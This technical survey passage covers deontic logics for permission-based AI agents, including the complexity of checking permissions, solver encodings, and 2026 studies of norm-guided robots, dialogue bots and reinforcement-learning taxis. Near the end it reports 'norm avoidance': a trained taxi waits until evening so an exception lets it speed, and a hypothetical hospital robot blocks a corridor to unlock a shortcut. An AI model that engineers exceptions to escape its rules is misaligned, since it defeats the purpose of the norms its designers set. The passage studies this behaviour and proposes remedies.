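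The choice of logic matters more than the definition suggests. Suppose the robot must not cross by default, must always keep its lights on, and may cross on green. In the simplest version of input/output logic, the test for strong permission at a green traffic light combines "cross" with "don't cross". Everything follows from this contradiction, including permission for the robot to switch its lights off, so its obligation to keep them on lapses whenever the traffic light is green. The article does not include this calculation, but the problem is a good reason to use one of the logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything.

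In Audun Stolpe's account of exemptions, which Governatori and colleagues summarize, a permission revises the obligations themselves, like an amendment that strikes out part of the law. An exemption from a ban exists if removing from the code whatever forbids an explicitly permitted act would remove the ban. The Mīmāṃsā logic that Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi published in 2025 also treats permissions as exceptions, but ones that it is better not to use.

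### Default rules

A third way to write exceptions comes from default logic. A default has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. It allows the conclusion to be drawn if the prerequisite is proved and nothing contradicts the justifications. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) build a proof system for obligations and permissions on this idea. Each step of a proof records what must and must not follow from the available information.

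One of their examples is the norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. The exception is recorded as something that must *not* follow, so the norm applies as long as nothing implies that it is night, and nobody has to prove that it is day. "You may cross on green unless an ambulance is approaching" would work the same way, so a robot that heard no ambulance would cross.

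When defaults conflict, there can be several sets of acceptable conclusions. Piazza and Sabatini choose a *credulous* approach, which accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one such set. They argue that a sceptical reasoner would discard too many viable obligations. Applied to Sea Watch 3, credulous reasoning would support a duty to assist in one set and a duty not to assist in another. This is useful to a captain who has to do one or the other and wants to know the reasons for each, but less useful to a robot that can do nothing.

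Their proof system derives exactly the credulous conclusions and supports weak forms of cautious monotony. In default theories of the kind they use, adding facts can invalidate a credulous conclusion, but adding default rules can't. A designer can therefore add default rules without making anything unacceptable that was acceptable before, just as adding permissions to a permission base doesn't remove earlier ones.

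## The cost of computing what is permitted

The robot at the intersection has two entries and 12 possible situations, so a person can work out its permissions by hand. A robot with hundreds of entries needs a program, which in Defeasible Deontic Logic runs in time proportional to the size of the theory. Preference-based logics require more computation because a conclusion has to hold in every model of the premises, and explicit permissions add to that computation.

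The premises entail a conclusion exactly when a single long formula, "if the premises hold throughout the context, so does the conclusion", is *valid*, meaning true in every model. An entailment checker therefore searches for a countermodel to this formula.

### Three levels of difficulty

Three complexity classes matter here. For someone running a checker, they mean roughly the following:

- *co-NP*: every invalid formula has a countermodel small enough to write down and verify quickly, although finding it may take very long.
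- *PSPACE*: a moderate amount of memory is enough, but the checker may have to explore a huge countermodel piece by piece, which can take exponential time.
- *EXPTIME*: the checker finishes in exponential time, and for the hardest problems in this class no method can always do better.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. The table shows the results for checking validity.

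| | One ranking for all situations | Rankings may differ between situations |
|---|---|---|
| Without △ | co-NP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| With △ | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-hard, exact cost unknown |

The top left entry holds for all four of Åqvist's systems. Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *On the Complexity of Conditional Logics*, proved the results that cover F+(CM) and G, and the one at the top right. The best known method for F allowed exponentially large countermodels until Rozplokhas showed how to rebuild any countermodel from a few of its worlds. In all four systems, the number of worlds in the rebuilt countermodel grows at most with the square of the formula's length. The bottom row comes from Ciabattoni and colleagues, who leave the exact complexity of differing lists to future work.

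These are worst-case results and don't rule out a useful checker, as *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) points out about similar results.

### Why explicit permissions need larger countermodels

Without △, one can shrink a countermodel for F+(CM) by extending its ranking until all its worlds are comparable and then keeping only a few of those worlds. This method fails with △ because, if two listed entries can't both be true, a world that satisfies one is always incomparable with a world that satisfies the other.

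Ciabattoni and colleagues use this to build formulas that are true only in enormous models. Here is a slightly simplified version. A robot passes n forks in a corridor, and l₁ means that it turns left at fork 1, r₁ that it turns right there, and so on. The atoms a₀, b₀, a₁, b₁ and so on are markers with no meaning of their own. The formula combines these statements:

1. Every lᵢ and every rᵢ is on the list, and lᵢ and rᵢ are never true together.
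2. The starting situation has the markers a₀ and b₀.
3. For each i below n, all the best situations with aᵢ have a left turn at the next fork, and all the best situations with bᵢ have a right turn there. All of these situations have both of the next markers, aᵢ₊₁ and bᵢ₊₁.

By smoothness, some best a₀-situation is at least as good as the start, and so is some best b₀-situation. One has a left turn at fork 1 and the other a right turn, so they are different. Both have the markers a₁ and b₁, so each leads to two more situations. For two forks, the result is this tree, with better situations higher up:

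```
 {l1, l2}   {l1, r2}     {r1, l2}   {r1, r2}
       \     /                 \     /
        {l1}                    {r1}
             \                /
                  start { }
```

Because l₁ is on the list, every situation at least as good as one with l₁ also has l₁, so the branches can't share any later situations. With 30 forks, about 150 short statements require more than a billion situations.

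If we delete the explicit permissions from the formula, 61 situations are enough: the start and two for each fork, arranged in a single line from worst to best. This calculation is not in the paper. Both branches from fork 1 can share the same two situations at fork 2, because nothing has to preserve which turn was taken at fork 1.

The tree also shows why the problem is PSPACE-hard. Each left or right turn can stand for setting a variable to true or false, so the leaves of the tree cover every combination of values. With some extra entries, the tree can represent a game in which two players take turns setting variables. Deciding whether the second player can always win such a game is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

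### Why the chains stay short

The tree for 30 forks is very wide but only 31 situations deep. Depth is never a problem, because Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that if a formula with n conditionals is true in some model with a shared list, it is also true in one where no chain of successively better situations is longer than n + 1.

This is because we can keep only the actual situation and, for each conditional P(φ/ψ) in the formula, all the best ψ-situations, without changing which conditionals are true. A chain can contain at most one of the best ψ-situations for each conditional, since if it contained two, the lower one would not be best. Including the actual situation, a chain therefore has at most n + 1 situations.

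A checker can therefore follow one branch at a time and reuse its memory for the next, so it never has to store the whole tree.

### The translation into quantified Boolean formulas

A *quantified Boolean formula* (QBF) is a propositional formula in which "for some" and "for all" range over truth values. For example, "for every value of x, there is a value of y such that exactly one of them is true" is a true QBF. Ciabattoni and colleagues translate the question whether a formula has a model into a QBF, which works as follows:

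1. Choose which △-formulas and which conditionals are true. All situations share one list, so these choices apply to the whole model.
2. Choose a situation in which the formula is true.
3. For each conditional P(φ/ψ) marked true, choose a situation with ψ and φ, and require ψ to be false in all better situations.
4. Check every chosen situation against the conditionals marked false. If P(φ/ψ) is marked false and the situation has both ψ and φ, choose a better situation with ψ. Every listed entry that was true must stay true.
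5. Repeat step 4 for the new situation, up to a depth of n + 1.

Using "for all conditionals marked false" keeps the translation short, because the QBF then needs only one copy of each level. In ordinary propositional logic, ten conditionals marked false would require ten copies of the next level, each with ten copies of the level after that.

Ciabattoni and colleagues don't work through an example, so this report gives the first steps for one query, whether the robot may cross on green. The premises are the two entries, the fact that the light has exactly one colour, and the possibility of crossing on green with no vehicle coming.

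1. Negate the query. We now look for a model in which all the premises hold but P(cross/green) is false.
2. List the parts. There are five atoms (red, green, orange, vehicle, cross), two △-formulas and three conditionals. These are P(cross/green), the possibility statement, and "it is possible that a premise fails". The last two count because ♢φ is short for P(φ/φ). Chains therefore need at most four situations.
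3. Mark the △-formulas and conditionals as true or false. Of the 32 ways to do this, only one can succeed: both entries are listed, the possibility statement is true, and the other two conditionals are false.
4. Since the possibility statement is true, choose a situation in which the light is green, no vehicle is coming and the robot crosses.
5. P(cross/green) is marked false, so there must be a better green situation. The green entry, "if the light is green, cross", must stay true in it, so the robot crosses there too.

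This better situation requires a still better one, and so on until the search reaches its depth limit and fails. No countermodel exists, so the robot may cross.

If we ask about red instead, the situation chosen in step 4 is not red, so it needs no better situation. The search succeeds, and that situation alone is a countermodel.

### A cheaper test for ordinary lists

The tree formula has plain obligations among its premises. A designer who supplies only a list, some facts and some possibility statements can use a much cheaper test, which is not in the paper. Suppose that all of these are propositional, as are the condition ψ and the act φ, that the premises are consistent, and that they include at least one possibility statement. K again stands for the facts. The premises entail P(φ/ψ) exactly when at least one possibility statement ♢π passes this check for every situation w that fits K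 and π:

- ψ is true in w.
- If a situation t fits K and ψ and satisfies every listed entry that w satisfies, then φ is true in t.

If ♢π passes, every model of the premises contains such a w. The permission then follows by smoothness, as it did for the earlier shortcut.

If no possibility statement passes, we can build a countermodel. For each statement, we take a situation w for which the check fails and, if ψ is true in w, a situation t in which φ is false. We also add ¬φ to the list. Any situation in which ψ and φ are both true is then one of the w's, and the t chosen for it is strictly better. So φ is false in all of the best ψ-situations.

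The countermodel has at most two situations per possibility statement, so these queries are no harder than co-NP. A SAT solver, which searches for truth values that satisfy a propositional formula, can run the check once for each possibility statement. For the robot, this gives the same four answers as the paper.

Ciabattoni and colleagues state the robot's queries for models in which lists may differ between situations, but their QBF translation requires all situations to share one list. The test also shows that this difference doesn't matter for ordinary queries. The proof that a passing statement gives permission works for each list separately, and the countermodel for a failing statement has a shared list.

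The test is less convenient if the designer wants to state that every combination is possible, because 50 atoms could require over 10¹⁵ possibility statements. One can instead ask whether *some* situation w that fits K passes the check, which is another form of the earlier shortcut. This question can be written as a QBF with one "for some" followed by one "for all", which is far simpler than the general translation.

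### Two tests for each prohibition or obligation

O\* depends on two permissions, so the checker runs twice. Crossing is defeasibly obligatory on green when the checker finds no countermodel to P(cross/green) but finds one to P(¬cross/green). F\* holds when these results are reversed, so the same two runs determine whether crossing is defeasibly obligatory, prohibited or neither.

Testing both whether an agent may cross and whether it may wait stays in PSPACE, since two PSPACE computations still need only polynomial memory. If the agent only wants to know whether it may act, it can safely treat an unfinished test as "no permission". But if the test for permission to wait doesn't finish, the same policy could make crossing look obligatory. An agent should therefore conclude that something is obligatory or prohibited only when both tests have finished.

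### Available software

Ciabattoni and colleagues write that their translation enables efficient automated deduction with QBF solvers. General-purpose solvers exist, such as DepQBF and CAQE, both cited in *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026). However, their paper reports no implementation or running times, so nobody has shown how long a list the method can handle. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) notes that, in general, pen-and-paper results can't establish whether an implementation will be useful in practice. Input/output logic already has a program, rio, released with *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025).

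For Åqvist's systems without △, Rozplokhas gives encodings for SAT solvers. They use one variable for each statement "world i is at least as good as world j" and one for each statement "formula ψ is true in world i". Further constraints express the truth conditions and the properties of the ranking, such as transitivity. A solution describes a countermodel, so the original formula is valid if the solver finds *no* solution. (The appendix says that it is valid if the encoding is valid, which is a slip.)

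He reports no running times either, and the encodings can become large. Under his construction for F+(CM), a formula with 30 conditional obligations may need 961 worlds. Writing out transitivity for every triple of worlds then takes almost 900 million constraints. He also shows that F+(CM) needs only models made of separate chains, so an implementer could avoid most of these constraints by fixing the chains in advance and letting the solver search only for what is true in each world.

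Parent and Benzmüller instead translate E and its extensions into higher-order logic, the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For E, there is a proof that a formula is valid exactly when its translation is. The tool Sledgehammer then searches for proofs by calling other provers, and Nitpick searches for finite countermodels. On a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory, Isabelle checked their whole file in 1 minute 50 seconds, solving 82 problems. Nitpick took 15 seconds of this to find 40 models, and Sledgehammer took most of the rest.

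These run times are encouraging, but the problems were mostly short axioms and models with a few worlds, not long lists of norms. Higher-order logic is also undecidable, so a search may end without an answer, whereas a SAT or QBF solver always finishes given enough time and memory. When Sledgehammer succeeds, it lists the facts it used but doesn't give a readable derivation, while Nitpick displays the complete countermodel. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent offer a proof system for E that could provide both readable derivations and countermodels, since a failed proof search yields a countermodel of moderate size. Parent and Benzmüller leave a comparison with such specialised provers to future work.

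The main advantage of Isabelle/HOL is that one can change the definition of "best" or drop transitivity by editing a few lines, whereas a new SAT encoding first needs a proof of how many worlds are enough. Isabelle/HOL therefore suits someone still choosing a logic. A robot deciding at the kerb needs a checker that reliably answers in time. For an ordinary list of permissions, the two-situation test with a SAT solver looks most promising, though nobody has timed it.

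## Formal norms in planning and learning agents

The robot at the intersection was given its facts, such as that the light was green or that no vehicle was coming. A working agent has to get such facts from a camera image or a sentence. It then has to derive which norms are in force, discard or penalize the options that break them, and choose an act. Ciabattoni and colleagues have not built such an agent, and they worked out their only case study, the intersection, on paper.

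Four works published between March and October 2026 cover more of the steps from norms to action. One tests an agent that needs permission before it acts. The other three start from prohibitions and obligations and let the agent do anything these don't address.

### Permission as a precondition

Olson and colleagues built SocialBot, a dialogue program on Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what they like and who may hear about it. When Jan asks what Karli likes, the program takes these steps:

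1. Translate Jan's question into a logical formula.
2. Look up Karli's preferences. If there are none, answer "I don't know".
3. Try to prove that Karli permits sharing the preference with Jan.
4. If the proof succeeds, answer the question. If it fails, reply "Sorry I can't say".

Permission is a precondition of the plan for answering, so the program can't carry out that plan without proving that it is permitted. Obligations only permit actions and don't trigger them. If Karli says "You must share my likes about AI", the program is permitted to share them once somebody asks.

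The two kinds of closure have separate rules. Under prohibitive closure, the program looks for an undefeated permission, while under permissive closure it looks for an undefeated prohibition. When one permission conflicts with one prohibition, both sets of rules give the same answer. The permission wins only if the user stated it later and it covers nothing outside the prohibition.

With more statements, the two sets of rules can disagree. The following example is not in the paper. Suppose Plato says, in this order:

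- "Do not share my drink preferences."
- "Do not share anything with Socrates."
- "You may share my drink preferences."
- "You may share anything with Socrates."

Socrates now asks which drinks Plato likes. With permissive closure, each permission cancels the matching ban, so the program may answer. With prohibitive closure, the program needs a single permission that neither ban defeats, and it has none. The ban on telling Socrates anything defeats the permission to share drink preferences, because that permission isn't limited to Socrates. The ban on sharing drink preferences defeats the permission to tell Socrates anything, because that permission isn't limited to drinks. The program refuses, although Plato has taken back both bans. This is a safe mistake, and Plato can correct it by saying "You may share my drink preferences with Socrates".

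Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, and it answered all of them correctly. Each dialogue contains only two statements about sharing, so a case like Plato's could not come up. The comparison was with random guessing among five responses, a very weak baseline. The test covers only one kind of act and only prohibitive closure. Its use of prohibitive closure makes this work the closest of the four to a permission-only regime, but the dialogues include prohibitions as well as permissions.

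Refusing is also an act, and SocialBot doesn't check whether it has permission to refuse. If Plato had stated no preferences, SocialBot would answer "I don't know", so Socrates can infer from "I can't say" that it is withholding something. A designer could prevent this by using the same reply in both cases.

### Filtering and penalising forbidden acts

A physical act is harder to check than an answer, because the robot first has to predict what the act will bring about. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, study this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite cell. They write its norms in Defeasible Deontic Logic, where rules can override each other. The main ones are:

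- The cube must stay out of the centre cell.
- If a sign is yellow, the robot must first bring the cube to a yellow cell. The sign then turns green, or red if the cube has already been in the centre.
- If the sign is green, the cube may enter the centre. This permission overrides the ban.
- If the sign is red, the arm must stop moving.
- If the cube is in the centre without permission, the robot must push it out.

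The rule about the red sign works indirectly. A red sign triggers an obligation to be in the centre, which conflicts with the ban on being there. Waldner and colleagues treat this conflict as permission both to be there and not to be there, and a further rule then forbids the arm to move. In a permission base, having both permissions would leave the robot free to choose either.

At each step, the planner builds a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long. A *world model*, a neural network trained to predict how the scene changes, estimates where each push would leave the cube. The robot carries out the first push of the chosen plan, then plans again. The agents differ in how they treat a push that they predict will cause a violation. Each agent had 400 runs, and the last column gives the share of runs in which no part of the cube entered the centre illegally.

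| Treatment of predicted violations | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre ban |
|---|---|---|
| ignore them | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| add a penalty to the plan | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| discard the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The penalty equals half a cell's width of distance from the goal, so the second agent breaks the ban whenever doing so brings the cube closer by more than that. The third agent can't make such trades, but it still breaks the ban by accident when a prediction is wrong. These accidents also cause most of its failures to reach the goal, because the sign turns red after an accident and the arm has to stop.

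Deriving the norms in force took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push. With a rule set this small, the logic adds almost nothing to the robot's response time.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, instead applies norms during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent is a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid that is prohibited from driving on the pavement, speeding, or stopping on the road.

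After each move, a component called the judge determines whether the taxi has violated a norm. It uses arguments from models of two stakeholders, a taxi company and the police. Suppose the taxi has stopped on a road beside an almost empty car park. The company's model supplies an argument for an exception, because taxis need to pick up passengers. The police model supplies the counterargument that there is a parking spot nearby. This defeats the exception, so the ban applies and the stop counts as a violation.

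One could simply subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. Alcaraz advises against this because, if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. The taxi instead learns two estimates for each action, one of future violations and one of future reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of these. In a worked example, the taxi has four options:

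| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. After two million training steps, it committed no violations in the basic environment and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a variant with different rewards, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points, again without violations.

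Alcaraz compares this agent only with a more tolerant version, which accepts up to one expected violation. In an environment with a shortcut across the pavement, the tolerant taxi took it for a higher reward. Both versions were trained with norms, so the experiments don't show how much reward an agent gives up by following them.

### When no option complies

SocialBot can always decline to answer, but a car in traffic always has to be somewhere, so its designer has to decide what it should do when every option breaks a norm.

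If no lawful plan reaches the goal, Waldner's filtering agent takes the lawful plan that gets the cube closest to it. If the cube is already in the forbidden cell, the rule about pushing it out applies instead. Waldner and colleagues tested this by changing the law during a run. After three steps, they set the sign back to white and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there with permission. By the next step, the robot had pushed the cube out in 114 of the 152 runs.

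If a designer deleted a robot's permission to cross an intersection while the robot was halfway across, the permission base would contain no rule for leaving the road, unless the designer had also listed "if the robot is already on the road, keep crossing".

Alcaraz's taxi picks the action with the fewest expected violations, counting all norms equally unless the designer gives them weights. Weights are central to *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026). ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) The designer writes *explicit* conditional norms, such as "if an emergency vehicle is approaching, move right". Whenever the condition holds, the car has an *implicit*, unconditional obligation to move right.

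This is factual detachment, which Åqvist's systems reject because it can produce contradictory duties. The logic here allows such duties. If there is a cyclist on the right and a second norm forbids moving right in that case, moving right is both obligatory and forbidden, but nothing else follows from the conflict. The logic stays this simple because each norm must concern a single atomic sentence. A designer therefore can't require "move right or stop", and Ross's paradox doesn't arise.

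The car then adds up the weights for each action and chooses the action with the lowest total. Suppose that staying, which ignores the emergency vehicle, has weight 1, and that moving right, towards the cyclist, has weight 2. The car stays.

With many norms and decisions, a program has to search for the cheapest combination. Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the task into *weighted partial MaxSAT*, a problem with hard constraints that a solution must satisfy and soft constraints that it may break at a price. The translation has four steps:

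1. Introduce a variable for each decision, such as *r* for "move right".
2. Use the agent's beliefs to work out which decisions would violate each norm.
3. For each norm, add a variable and a hard constraint that makes it true exactly when the decision violates the norm.
4. For each norm, add a soft constraint that this variable is false, with the norm's weight as the price.

If the car believes that both the emergency vehicle and the cyclist are there, the first norm is violated when *r* is false and the second when *r* is true. The solver has to break one soft constraint, and it breaks the one with the lower penalty. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not implemented the translation yet, so there are no running times.

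Minimising violations is very different from refusing every act without permission. The logic has no explicit permissions, so an act that no norm mentions violates nothing and carries no penalty, even if the designer failed to foresee it. Under prohibitive closure, the agent can't choose such an act.

Weights also add up in ways a designer may not expect. If staying in lane violated three minor norms of weight 1, the car would move towards the cyclist. In a permission base, no number of other norms can create a permission to do that. But it also gives no guidance when the agent has permission for neither option. A designer could combine the two methods, so that the agent acts on permissions while it has any and compares weights only when it has none. None of the four works tests this combination.

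### From perception to atomic sentences

Every derivation in a permission base starts from atomic sentences, such as "the light is green", that are either true or false. Waldner's robot has to estimate whether they are true. It sees a small colour image, and trained *probes* read the cube's position from the world model's internal state. Predicted positions were off by 3.1 cm on average, and by 19 cm or more for one push in a hundred. The cells are 13.3 cm wide, so the robot could be wrong by more than a whole cell.

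Because of these errors, some pushes that the robot classified as legal ended in the forbidden cell. An otherwise identical agent that received exact positions from the simulator obeyed the law in 93% of runs, compared with 64.7% for the agent that relied on predictions. (This is slightly below the figure in the table because it covers all the laws.) The errors also caused false alarms. Of 129 orders to push the cube out of the centre, 68 were given when the cube wasn't there.

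Because the robot at the kerb acts only on permissions, it waits longer than necessary if it misses a green light, but if it mistakes red for green, it derives a permission to cross that it doesn't have. The designer of such an agent should therefore require more certainty for facts that support a permission to move than for facts that support staying still.

Waldner and colleagues greatly improved the robot's performance with a simple safety margin. When the planner treated the cube as if it extended 4 cm further, the robot obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs. It also reached the goal more often, because fewer accidents turned the sign red. The margin did not cover the largest errors.

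Even with perfect perception, someone has to decide what an atomic sentence means. "The cube is in the centre cell" could refer to the middle of the cube or to any part of it, and to the whole movement or only to the moments when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs of the filtering agent in all four ways:

| Part of the cube that counts | Whole movement | Only at rest |
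|---|---|---|
| its middle | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| any part | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The robot behaves identically in all four cells, but compliance varies by 32 percentage points. The same question arises for "the robot crosses", which might become true when a wheel leaves the kerb or only when the whole robot is on the road. In Alcaraz's worked example, somebody had to decide that a parking spot is "near" if a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces.

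Waldner and colleagues recommend that whoever drafts a rule also specify how to measure compliance with it. This is good advice for permission bases too, because the logic can be used to derive what follows from "cross" but not to check whether the engineer and the designer mean the same thing by it.

### Norms that depend on beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni let the designer handle uncertainty in the norm itself, instead of through a safety margin in the planner. In their logic, an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Its beliefs may be false, but they are consistent, and the agent always knows what it believes.

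Consider two norms for a car that might have to make way for an emergency vehicle:

- If you believe that there is a cyclist on the right, don't move right.
- If you can't rule out a cyclist on the right, don't move right.

A designer can forbid a car from moving right if it knows there is a cyclist, or forbid it unless the car knows there is none. When a parked van blocks the car's view, only the second norm forbids moving right. The condition "if there is a cyclist" doesn't specify which norm the designer wants.

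With an ordinary condition, the car has to estimate the penalty for a decision without knowing whether the norm applies. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case. With the weights from before, moving right might incur a penalty of 2 and staying certainly incurs a penalty of 1, so a car with a blocked view stays. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have incurred no penalty and been the better decision, even though staying was best given the car's beliefs.

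They prove that the two always coincide under certain assumptions, mainly that the conditions of all norms concern only the agent's own beliefs and that these beliefs are true. Their MaxSAT translation also needs the first assumption, but not the second. In a rewritten version of the example, the car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. It must not move right if it can't rule one out. A car with a blocked view now complies fully by staying, whether or not there is a cyclist.

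But the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, so rewriting the norms removed the violation without improving the outcome. The theorem guarantees that the car makes the best decision by the norms as written, so its usefulness depends on how well the designer chose them.

The same idea helps with permission bases. The following comparison is not in either paper. Suppose that an emergency vehicle is approaching and that all combinations of the other facts and movements are possible. The first list has these two entries:

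- "If an emergency vehicle is approaching and there is no cyclist on the right, move right."
- "Otherwise, stay in lane."

The second list is the same, except that "there is no cyclist on the right" becomes "the car has ruled out a cyclist on the right". The earlier shortcut for finding permissions gives these results:

| What the car knows | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| there is no cyclist | must move right | must move right |
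| there is a cyclist | must stay | must stay |
| nothing about a cyclist | no permission for either | must stay |

A car with a blocked view doesn't know which entry of the first list applies, so it has no permission to do anything. It always knows which entry of the second list applies, because the condition concerns its own information. The designer doesn't need a logic of belief for this, since "the car has ruled out a cyclist" can be an ordinary atomic sentence. But if the car wrongly rules out a cyclist, it will be permitted, and even obliged, to move right.

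### Enforcement

A correct derivation has no effect unless something stops the agent from acting against it. In SocialBot, the check is part of the plan for answering questions. This works as long as every plan contains such a check. If a programmer adds a plan without one, the agent can carry it out without permission. In Waldner's filtering agent, the planner discards forbidden pushes before they reach the motors, so the check covers every push the robot considers.

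Alcaraz's judge is needed only during training, and removing it afterwards keeps the stakeholders' arguments private. The taxi then relies on its learned estimates, and nothing checks its individual acts. Alcaraz suggests reconnecting the stakeholder models after an accident to help investigators find the cause. This is too late for an agent that must have a permission for each act. Such an agent needs a check while it is running, because an estimate of zero violations doesn't prove that anything on a list supports the act.

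Waldner's system logs each decision with the rule that applied and the facts it relied on, which helps engineers find out why a check failed. For the filtering agent, the centre ban was in force at 841 steps, and the cube was actually outside the centre at 766 of them. An engineer can compare the log with the true positions to tell whether the reasoning was wrong or the robot had misjudged where the cube was. A permission-based agent could log the set of entries behind each permission in the same way.

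An agent can also pass every check and still defeat the purpose of a norm. In one of Alcaraz's environments, a taxi running late with a passenger in the evening could be exempt from the speed limit. The taxi learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger, so that it could drive fast without committing a violation. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside.

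His remedy is to track whether the agent itself brought about the exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent first minimises violations, then breaches of norms whose exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximises reward. Waiting for the evening so it could speed would then count against the taxi.

Conditional permissions can lead to the same behaviour. A hospital robot that is permitted to cut through a ward if the corridor is blocked could park a trolley in the corridor and then take the shortcut. The earlier advice to put only settled facts into the condition doesn't prevent this, because once the trolley is there, the blockage is a settled fact. Prohibitive closure gives some protection, since the robot also needs permission to leave a trolley in the corridor. But a designer might well grant that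 permission for another reason, such as delivering meals. Before adding a conditional permission, the designer should check whether any act already permitted can make its condition true.
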